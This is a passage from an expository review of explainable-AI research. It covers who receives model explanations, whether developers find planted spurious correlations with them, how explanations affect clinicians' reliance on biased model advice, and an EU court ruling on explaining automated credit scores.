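In the second set, about thirty people at about twenty organisations described explanations that were already in use. Around half of these people were research scientists or engineers and a third were executives. The others were professors who had advised companies. Bhatt and colleagues give eight examples of what they found:

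| Purpose of the model | Kind of explanation | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
| Assessing insurance risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Finding malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
| Distributing cash | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Detecting smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Judging whether posts are positive or negative | Feature attribution | Quality-assurance engineers |
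| Access to Medicare, a US public health insurance scheme | Counterfactual | Engineers |
| Detecting objects in images | Smallest change that fools the model | Quality-assurance engineers |

Engineers read the explanations in five of the eight cases, and end users, such as loan officers, read them in the other three. None of the explanations went to the borrower, driver or patient whose case the model was assessing. Bhatt and colleagues selected these examples, so the proportions mean little by themselves, but they found the same pattern in the interviews as a whole. Most deployments were for engineers, who used explanations to debug a model or to check that it was working sensibly before release.

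They conclude that explanations seldom reached "end users", by which they mostly mean affected people. They call loan officers and content moderators "domain experts", and found that these were the second most common readers. So professionals inside institutions did receive explanations, and mainly the public went without.

### An explanation that adds up

The most common explanations in the study were feature attributions based on Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. Shapley values divide the winnings among players who have worked together. In a model, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the winnings.

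Suppose a model gives an average applicant a 10% risk of default. For one applicant, a low income alone would raise the risk to 20%, existing debt alone would raise it to 30%, and together they raise it to 50%. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes after debt, so its share is the average, 15 points. Debt adds 20 or 30 points, so its share is 25. The shares add up to the full 40-point rise, a property known as completeness. The number of combinations doubles with every extra input and exceeds a billion billion for a model with 60 inputs, so companies use approximations.

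Companies used completeness to compare explanations for the loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators in the table. Completeness is a sensible requirement for an attribution, but it is a mathematical property and has no bearing on whether a loan officer made a better decision after reading the attribution. The other standards in the table are also mathematical. If an explanation serves its readers by improving what they do next, none of the standards in these eight examples measured that. The table shows which professionals outside the engineering team received an explanation, but not whether it helped them.

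### Explanations that stopped short of the customer

Several of the organisations wanted to explain their models to the public but hadn't managed to. One of them, which the study calls Organization A, explained credit-risk models for financial institutions. Risk analysts read the attributions before a model's launch to check whether the model relied on the same features a person would, and the staff who made lending decisions could also see them. In principle, customer-support staff could have told an applicant that "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Organization A hoped that customers would eventually see these explanations, but they weren't seeing them at the time of the interviews.

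The company would have had to decide why customers needed an explanation before it could give them one. Freiesleben and König observe that age is no use in advice on how to get a loan, because nobody can become younger. But if a customer wants to contest a refusal, the fact that age was a factor may be the most important thing to know.

Organization C had a plainly lay purpose. It wanted to find mistakes in people's Medicare applications and show them how to put the mistakes right. For this it used counterfactual explanations, which are solutions to the following problem:

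minimise *d*(*x*, *c*) subject to *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*c*)

Here, *x* is the application, *f* is the model, *c* is an altered application and *d* measures how much the two applications differ. The solution is the smallest change that gives a different result. An applicant could use it as advice, but the readers in the table are engineers. They averaged the distances over many applications to compare models by robustness, or how hard it is to change a model's result. Engineers who moderate images solve much the same problem when they look for the smallest change that would get a banned picture past the filter.

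An insurer, Organization F, tried to show its customers which past drivers had most influenced the price of their policies. The calculation was too slow to be practical, and it often picked out the same drivers for everyone because a few very unusual records had influenced the whole model. These drivers were the least like the customer, so they didn't help explain the price, although they might have helped someone looking for odd records in the data.

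Other organisations also had problems with slow calculation and with finding counterfactuals that were possible in real life. Three organisations raised data privacy, since an explanation can reveal something about the model or the people in its training data. Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations had no clear way of deciding what they wanted an explanation for. One research scientist said that senior managers had strongly promoted explainability and that it had sometimes become a box to tick.

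The most revealing reason is that explanations could conflict with the judgement of specialists, which organisations generally took as the standard. Some had a specialist check each explanation before any user saw it. When an explanation looks wrong to a specialist, the method may have misdescribed the model, or it may have correctly described a model that relies on a misleading pattern in the data. An engineer can investigate which it is, and in the second case can work on fixing the model. The customer has at least as much reason to be told, because the misleading pattern may be why they were refused a loan. If a company releases only the explanations its experts find sensible, customers will tend to see the ones that make the model look good.

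### How far the interviews can be trusted

Most of the organisations in the second set belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice in the use of AI. These organisations were probably more interested in explaining their models than most, so the public may have received even less explanation from others. But about half of the people interviewed were engineers and research scientists, who would know most about their own uses of explanations. The study included no interviews with borrowers or patients.

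Bhatt and colleagues focused on local explanations, partly because they considered these the most relevant to end users. That focus should have made lay readers easier to find, yet engineers were still the main audience. It also limits what the study can show about global explanations. No interviewees reported using global explanations in a deployed system, though some had studied them in research.

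The evidence that explainable AI was meant for lay audiences is much stronger than the evidence that they used it. Even the evidence about aims is limited, since DARPA had analysts and operators in mind and Biecek and Samek's survey was informal. The best direct evidence of use is a set of interviews from before 2020, in which explanations went mainly to engineers, and after them to professionals such as loan officers. Companies described customers as people they hoped to reach. The interviews rule out the idea that explainable AI had always served the public and been of no interest to developers, but they can't show who reads explanations today.

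## Developers searching for a fault in a model

Engineers were the most common readers of explanations in the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues. They should also be the easiest to help, since they usually have the model's weights, its training data and the skill to run further tests. If explanations don't help them, the reason is unlikely to be a lack of access or skill.

Developers often have to look for spurious correlations, where a feature of the training data tends to appear with the right answer but has no meaningful connection to it. Suppose a model learns to detect knee arthritis from X-rays taken at two hospitals. One is a specialist clinic where most patients have arthritis, and its scanner prints a small mark in the corner of each image. The model can score well by relying on the mark instead of signs of the disease, and it will pass a test on more X-rays from the same two hospitals.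 But it will miss cases of arthritis at a third hospital, where the scanner prints no mark.

Real models have similar faults. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) cite one that detected hip fractures partly by the type of scanner. Earlier evidence was mixed on whether explanations could catch such faults. The tool LIME had shown that an image model recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but in other studies practitioners and researchers had struggled to use explanations to find faults. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations would still work for someone who didn't know what to look for.

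### Planting a fault

They planted the faults themselves, so that they knew what each model relied on. Their images were hand X-rays, which show how far a child's bones have developed, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. In one experiment they added a hospital tag reading "MGH" to the X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. In others they added a pattern of stripes or blurred the background. They then trained models on the altered images and measured how far each model depended on the signal:

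spurious score = P(prediction with the signal = *j* | prediction without the signal ≠ *j*)

Here, *j* is the class whose training images carried the signal. A score of 0.9 means that the model moved 90% of the X-rays it had put in other classes to "pre-puberty" when the tag was added. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

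The researchers tested three types of post hoc explanation, which people apply to a model after training. The first was feature attribution, and they tried four methods that produce heat maps of the image. The second was concept activation, using a tool named TCAV. From a user's example images of a concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag, TCAV estimates how much that concept affects a prediction. The third type ranks the training images by their influence on the model's result for a new image.

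The researchers scored how similar pairs of heat maps were, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover the four attribution methods on the hand X-rays.

| Heat maps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model, image with the signal; ideal map that marks only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
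| Spurious and normal models, image with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Spurious and normal models, image without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |

The spurious model's maps highlighted the tag in images that contained it, but mostly failed to highlight the blur. The normal model's maps of tagged images looked moderately similar to the spurious model's, so an engineer could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the normal model relied on the tag.

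### Confirming a fault and discovering one

An engineer who already suspects the tag can choose an X-ray that has one and check whether the explanation of the "pre-puberty" prediction highlights it. TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes once the researchers had supplied examples of them. Similarly, the training images ranked as most influential for a spurious model's prediction on a tagged X-ray tended to have tags too.

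An engineer who does not suspect the tag may never check for it. If she explains only untagged X-rays, no attribution map can highlight a tag. With TCAV, she would probably test clinical concepts such as the wrist, and for those the researchers found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. Three of the four attribution methods produced noticeably different maps for the two models on untagged images, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39. But in practice an engineer has no sound copy of the model to compare it with.

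This is a strict test of discovery, because an engineer who browsed the training data would see many tagged X-rays. She would still have to recognise the tag as a problem, and false alarms on normal models would make the maps hard to trust.

The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend each of several dog-breed models for use. Each person saw either one type of explanation or only the models' predictions, and some were warned about possible spurious signals. Without a warning, the median rating for a spurious model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the explanations. People who saw explanations still did not reject the spurious model, and those who saw the training-image rankings gave normal models a median of 3 as well. Among people who were warned, only those using TCAV rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2. Only 51 of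 the 200 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, so the ratings are weak evidence about professional developers.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more hopeful view of discovery. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on signals the user doesn't know about. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective".

### Data scientists and their charts

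In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied readers with more relevant experience. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work, and built six such problems into a task about predicting who earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Eleven people who worked with machine learning then explored the data and a trained model with one of two popular tools. One was SHAP, which gives feature attributions based on Shapley values. The other was InterpretML, which builds a generalised additive model. This kind of model adds up a separate effect for each input, so a user can plot the effect of age, for example, as a single curve.

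For one problem, Kaur and colleagues changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. This imitated a common way of filling in missing values and made the predicted income jump at 38. Four of the eleven participants noticed something wrong. Another saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as identifying one. They rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

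A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience used the same data and tools. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. This group had less confidence in the model but was no less inclined to consider it ready for use. For any type of chart, at most 5.6% of participants could say what the score axis meant.

People using InterpretML read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than those using SHAP. People with more machine-learning experience also read the charts more accurately, and they were more cautious about releasing the model. Data scientists might do better with data they know well, and survey participants couldn't run their own tests. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of the ten practitioners answered questions successfully with a different tool, although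 they struggled with some of the statistics behind it.

### Builders, breakers and consumers

Other people can help developers work out what might be wrong with a model. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and distinguished three roles. Builders design, train and test models and connect them to the company's data. Breakers look for problems with a model and may know little about machine learning. They include doctors and business analysts who know the subject, product managers, and auditors who check that a model complies with the law. Consumers, such as a bank employee handling a loan request, use the model's results.

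Many builders had tried LIME and SHAP but were uneasy about them. One found that LIME gave very different results from one run to the next. A common alternative was to work with breakers on a set of test cases for which everyone knew how the model should behave.

In the arthritis example, a radiologist might know that one clinic's scanner prints a mark. Once she tells the engineer, the engineer has a specific suspicion to confirm, and the tools work better for that. The engineer also needs her to say whether the mark has any medical meaning. Adebayo and colleagues accept that deciding whether a signal is spurious takes knowledge of the subject.

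Some faults lie outside the model. Model builders told Hong and colleagues about problems that appeared only after they connected a model to live data. It could then take days to find which part of the system was responsible. An explanation of the model's prediction would be little help if the model's input data had changed.

### Heat maps and watermarks in 2026

Some more recent evidence on heat maps is even less encouraging. In a well-known success from 2019, a heat map drew researchers' attention to a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The watermark was more common on pictures of horses than on pictures of cars, and the researchers concluded that the map had revealed what the model relied on. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested that conclusion with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained some models on pictures in which 80% of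 the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. They trained others with the watermark on half the pictures of each animal, so that it gave no clue to which animal was shown, and others with no watermark.

The first group of models did learn to use the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on both animals. But all five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, however the model had been trained. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training or evenly spread explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in importance, while the presence of a watermark in the picture explained 61% to 70%. The methods' importance maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the model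 at all.

The maps may not have been entirely wrong. Models trained on images without watermarks also scored lower when dogs were more likely to have one (0.85 instead of 0.90), so the watermark evidently affected them. A map could correctly show this effect and still mislead a developer who wanted to know whether the model had learned a shortcut in training.

### Where debugging succeeded

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) had more success with sound. The researchers added coughs to the recordings used to train a model that recognises emotions. In a happy clip with an added cough, the explanation of the faulty model gave most importance to the cough. The explanation of a model trained on the original recordings gave most importance to the word "great" and much less to the cough. Across the test clips, the method located the coughs with an average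 score of 0.92 out of 1. The researchers believe the method would have exposed the fault to someone unaware of it, but they already knew about the coughs.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated part of the search for shortcuts in models that classify text. One such task is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data for this task, the word "never" is more common in contradictions, but that alone doesn't show that a model relies on it.

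The program first has a language model read examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that can check any text. It keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. The program then has a language model edit texts to remove a pattern without changing the relationship between the sentences, and measures the effect on the classifier:

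Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited text) − *p*(label | original text)

If removing "never" lowered the probability of "contradiction" from 0.80 to 0.55, the change in probability, Δ*p*, would be −0.25. If the probability falls consistently over many texts, that is good evidence that the classifier relied on the word.

The classifier BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on six. RoBERTa did not rely on the patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used, so a list of correlations in the data would have misrepresented RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns to adjust the classifiers and raised their accuracy on a test for such shortcuts by up to 12.58 percentage points. On a different task, judging whether reviews were positive or negative, the program correctly detected no shortcuts.

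The program rediscovered faults that researchers had documented years earlier, and the language model that proposed the patterns may have been trained on text about them. The program could also miss any fault that can't be expressed in a line of code. Still, it gives an engineer a list of suspected faults and a test of each one that doesn't depend on how a picture looks, both of which engineers with heat maps lacked in the earlier experiments.

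### A tool for the developer's question

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) deals with models that base their predictions on a set of concepts a person can inspect. In six sessions, computer-science graduate students marked the concepts they thought were spurious, so they had to recognise spurious concepts but not come up with them. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) presents a method for tracing a fault to the stages of training that produced it. Its examples include a model that classifies people as blonde or not and may rely on their gender to do so. The method could help an engineer repair the model, but only after someone has found the fault.

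In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025), 89% of practitioners agreed that a tool for explaining code-writing models could be useful for improving them, but this figure doesn't measure how many faults they found by using it.

In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose judging explanation methods by how much they help repair a faulty reinforcement learning agent. Such agents learn from rewards. The researchers plan to give a language model a deliberately broken agent and an explanation method, then measure how well the agent performs after the model tries to repair it. For comparison, another language model would attempt the repair without the method. They adapt the idea from tests in which auditors search language models for planted behaviour.

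The proposal has no results yet, but Rachum and colleagues cite earlier successes. In a 2021 study of a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship, explanations raised the share of non-experts who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%. A 2025 method for finding and repairing faults increased a driving agent's reward by up to 273% without retraining.

Three of the planned faults show why it isn't enough to say that a tool is for developers. An agent moves around a grid that has a large treasure worth 10 points and small ones worth 1. In all three cases it stays near the small treasures, but for different reasons. Training may have penalised every step, set the large treasure's reward at only 1.5 points, or used a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. The discount factor sets how much value a reward loses with each step the agent must wait for it. At 0.99, a large treasure five steps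 away is worth 0.99⁵ × 10 = 9.5 points, more than a small one next to the agent. At 0.3, it is worth only 0.02, against 0.3 for the small one.

A heat map of a single move might accurately highlight the nearby small treasure in all three cases, but the engineer still wouldn't know which setting to change. She would learn more from a chart of how the agent values the large treasure at different distances, because with the wrong discount factor that value would fall by 70% with every extra step.

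## Doctors who receive a model's advice with an explanation

A doctor has fewer ways to check a model than its developer. She usually sees the result for one patient and cannot retrain the model or look through its training data. She has to treat the patient whether or not the result makes sense, and she reads the explanation to help her decide whether to follow the model's advice in that case. Researchers can test how well explanations help by having clinicians make decisions with no model, with a model's advice, and with the advice plus an explanation.

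### Following good advice and rejecting bad

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance, though it notes that researchers have not settled on one. People rely on a model appropriately when they agree with its correct recommendations and disagree with its incorrect ones. For a yes-or-no decision, this comes down to two rates:

*a* = P(doctor follows the advice | advice is correct)

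*r* = P(doctor rejects the advice | advice is wrong)

If the model is right in a share *p* of cases, the doctor's accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*. A doctor who always follows the model has *a* = 1 and *r* = 0, so they are as accurate as the model.

Suppose an explanation only makes advice more persuasive, so that the doctor's accuracy when the model is right (*a*) rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the doctor's accuracy when it is wrong (*r*) falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If the model is right 90% of the time, the doctor's overall accuracy rises from 78% to 85%. For a group of patients on whom the same model is right only 30% of the time, it falls from 66% to 55%. An experiment that used mostly correct advice would record only the improvement.

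*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice.

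### A biased model shown to 457 clinicians

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations would help clinicians reject advice from a deliberately flawed model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). They worked in 13 US states (AHRQ PSNet, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024).

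The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) each were to be a cause. They assessed two patients without a model and six with a model's score from 0 to 100 for each disease. The model was biased for three of those six. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone.

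The website Syfrah reproduces the trial's registry entry, which describes three biased models. One always gave a high score for heart failure if the patient had a body mass index of 30 or more, another for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, and the third for COPD if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the standard model scored the other two diseases. The explanation was a heat map that appeared over the X-ray whenever a score was above 50. Nobody told the clinicians whether a prediction came from the standard model or a biased one.

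Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) gives the clinicians' accuracy without a model, their accuracy with the biased model, and the differences used to calculate the other figures below.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
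| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding heat maps reduced that loss by only 2.2 points. Suman Pal, a hospital doctor who was not involved in the research, said in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* that the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm.

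The heat maps did show the faults. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios that the map for the model biased towards heart failure highlighted body fat. The University of Michigan describes an X-ray on which the model biased by age marked the bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

A clinician who sees a bright patch on a collarbone in a heat map might think that the model used the patient's age, or that the heat map is misleading, as it was with watermarks in the experiment by Clark and colleagues. Even a clinician who correctly guesses "age" may not object, since old age does raise the risk of pneumonia. A single heat map cannot show that the model wrongly treated every patient over 80 as a likely case.

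The experiment was artificial in ways that could have affected the result in either direction. Half of the model's predictions were biased, probably far more than a hospital would tolerate, which should have made the fault easier to notice. But the clinicians had only a few cases to learn how the model behaved, and they could not examine the patient or ask a colleague.

### Doses in intensive care

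Many treatment decisions, unlike diagnoses, have no agreed right answer. One example is how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, in sepsis cases. Each doctor worked through 16 cases under four conditions: with no advice, with the doses other doctors had chosen, with a model's suggested doses, and with the model's doses plus a feature attribution.

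The model's suggestion changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed without advice, and by 85 ml an hour when it came with an explanation. Seeing the doses other doctors had chosen changed it by 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant. The model's advice also had about the same influence on the vasopressor dose with and without an explanation. Because nobody knows the best dose for these patients, the experiment measured how much advice influenced doctors, not whether they were right to follow it.

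Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the advice alone may already have persuaded every doctor who could be persuaded, or that the explanation was too basic. Some doctors commented that the inputs it listed made no physiological sense. That could be a good reason to reject the advice, but the model could also have found a real pattern that doctors don't know about, and a doctor with one case cannot tell which is true. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice, so favourable ratings would have been a poor guide to their prescribing.

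The same researchers later used a more realistic setting. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulation suite, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. The doctors wore glasses that tracked their gaze. They chose their doses, then saw a recommendation that the researchers had invented, either safe or unsafe, together with four kinds of explanation. They could then change their doses.

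Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations, or pauses of the gaze, compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the experiment had too few doctors to distinguish this increase from chance, so it cannot rule out that explanations helped some of them. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were again did not correlate with their behaviour, in this case how much they looked at each one.

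The doctors did not simply adopt the unsafe doses. Their final vasopressor dose was on average 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from the unsafe recommendation, compared with 0.04 from the safe one. The gap is partly because an unsafe dose is far from what any doctor would choose. That also makes unsafe doses easier to catch, since a doctor who knows the usual range can see that a dose is extreme without knowing how the model arrived at it. A misleadingly high score for heart failure is harder to catch because a high score looks ordinary in a breathless patient with obesity.

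### What 51 imaging studies measured

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of models that read medical images. Of the 34 studies that directly measured the effect on diagnostic decisions, 23 reported an improvement. However, some of these compared a model with an explanation to no model, so their results include any effect of the advice itself.

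In one of the 23 studies, 35 neurosurgeons read the same 25 brain scans three times. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, then 87.7% with the model's prediction, and then 88.5% with a heat map added to the prediction. The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the six-point gain, and the further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% changed for the worse.

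Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the model's predictions, although the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, which they left out of their main count because people had drawn the explanations by hand. Heat maps, with or without numerical scores, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions.

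Clinicians' opinions were much more favourable. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, but more trust is an improvement only when the model is reliable enough to justify it. When researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on what six kinds of explanation meant, the doctors often understood less than they thought.

Hardly any of this research took place during real care. In one exception, 45 emergency physicians received a model's predictions with heat maps while interpreting chest X-rays for Covid-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another study, at three medical centres, reported a significant improvement. Of the 51 studies, 33 involved ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues judged only eight to have a low risk of bias. None of the 51 followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when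 to distrust a model, and Ud Din and colleagues found no measurements of patient outcomes.

### Explanations that improved decisions

Some experiments did find a benefit from the explanation itself. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those given a model's advice with explanations reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, against 79.1% for those given the advice alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on X-rays with and without lesions. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, which implies that the explanations helped by reducing false alarms.

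This task may have suited an explanation unusually well, because the explanation points to evidence that a radiologist can judge for herself. If a heat map marks a spot on the lung, she can look at the spot and decide whether it is a lesion. An intensive-care doctor who is given a list of the inputs that raised a suggested dose of fluid has nothing comparable to inspect.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy in remote consultations for throat infections. But the model's advice was correct in every case, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have improved their accuracy. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice might have had a different effect.

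The two studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues that found less reliance on wrong predictions both used explanations designed to slow the reader down. One gave ten clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues think these methods work because clinicians have to compare alternatives and cannot just look at a highlighted area. Both studies are small, but they tested what matters, which is whether explanations make clinicians less likely to rely on wrong predictions.

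In one study of prostate scans, ten radiologists found heat maps hard to understand and of no clinical use, largely because the maps marked the wrong places. In another study, seven radiologists who could explore an explanation in terms of medical concepts scored the scans more accurately. The studies were very different and included few radiologists, so they are only weak evidence that doctors do better with explanations in the vocabulary they already use.

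### One patient and a pattern across many

A doctor could in principle work out that a model is biased, but it would take more patients than she is likely to see in a short time. Suppose a sound model would give a high heart-failure score to half of all patients with obesity and respiratory failure, while a biased model gives one to all of them. She starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the model has this fault. After *n* such patients in a row with high scores, the chance is:

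P(fault | *n* high scores) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5ⁿ)

It is 2% after one patient and only 7% after three, but 91% after ten. Anyone with access to the hospital's stored scores could look up ten such patients in a few minutes, without knowing their true diagnoses. The doctor would have to meet them one at a time, probably among many other patients, and remember what they had in common. She would also have to think of checking weight, and developers faced the same difficulty with planted faults.

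A doctor can reject a model's advice about a patient on the basis of her own examination, without proving that the model is biased. But the clinicians in the JAMA experiment were right only 73% of the time without a model, so a high score that contradicted their first impression was often worth taking seriously. Doctors also had little time to weigh the advice. The intensive-care doctors took about 80 seconds over each written case, and just over five minutes in the simulation suite.

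Explanations have exposed faults like these when researchers studied a model as a whole. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. Its predictions may have been right for many patients but would have gone wrong if visiting habits changed. In another example, researchers used heat maps and computer-altered X-rays to show that models for detecting Covid-19 relied on details such as the letter "R" that marks the patient's right side. These researchers were looking for such shortcuts and could compare many images, whereas a doctor has only one image to look at while treating a patient.

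If someone other than the doctor finds the model's fault, the hospital could hide the unreliable predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for respiratory failure. When the model was wrong about a condition, the clinicians' decisions were 62% accurate without its predictions and 50% accurate with them. Replacing the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Clinicians who saw the message also left more conditions untreated than they did with no model, even though they had confirmed that the message didn't indicate whether the patient was ill. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, which no hospital could do for a new patient.

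### What an explanation can still do for a doctor

An explanation may help a doctor treat a patient even if it cannot help her judge the model. Abgrall and colleagues describe warning systems for critical illnesses such as sepsis that show which factors raised a patient's predicted risk. A doctor can then concentrate on the factors she can change, and use the explanation when she discusses treatment with the patient or the family. Both uses depend on the explanation accurately reflecting how the model made its prediction. Even then, a factor that raised the predicted risk may not have caused the illness.

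She might also catch a mistake in the data, as the lender's employee does with a wrongly entered salary. For example, the data might show very low blood pressure when she has just measured it as normal. This kind of error concerns the one patient she knows most about, unlike a systematic bias.

Abgrall and colleagues compare the role clinicians could play in evaluating models with their role in monitoring drugs, where doctors report suspected side effects after a medicine is on sale. A single report that a model had marked a patient's bones when predicting pneumonia would prove very little, but twenty such reports from different hospitals would give a developer or an auditor a specific fault to test for. Explanations shown to individual doctors would then also help developers and auditors, who could compare many cases.

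The case against explaining models to clinicians, as Abgrall and colleagues present it, is that doctors already use paracetamol and MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work. But other people have tested these on large numbers of patients and told doctors about the risks. Abgrall and colleagues suggest something similar for models, a sheet of "model facts" covering the training data, clinical test results and the situations in which performance may get worse. Doctors shown the heat map for the model biased towards heart failure had to work out its fault themselves from a patch of highlighted fat. If testers had found the fault, they could have used the sheet to warn doctors to disregard a high score for anyone with a body mass index of 30 or more.

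## A customer refused a phone contract after an automated credit check

A customer turned down because of a credit score may not know the score, and she can't check it the way a doctor who distrusts a model's advice can examine the patient again. In the European Union, she can ask how the score was produced. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what the answer must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025).

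The customer, known as CK, wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract in Austria. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness as too low. Nothing in the judgment indicates that the agency used machine learning, but the law covers any fully automated decision that seriously affects a person.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, they can contest it, give their own view and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation.

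The Court had held in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the agency's client draws heavily on it when deciding about a contract. An agency whose score is used this way therefore can't object that it only calculates the score and that its client makes the decision.

### A good score and a refusal

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her the information. The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court. It had already given her a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting", and it argued that a trade secret meant it owed her nothing more. In October 2019 the court ruled that this information did not let her understand how the score was produced, and that the company had at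 least failed to justify withholding more.

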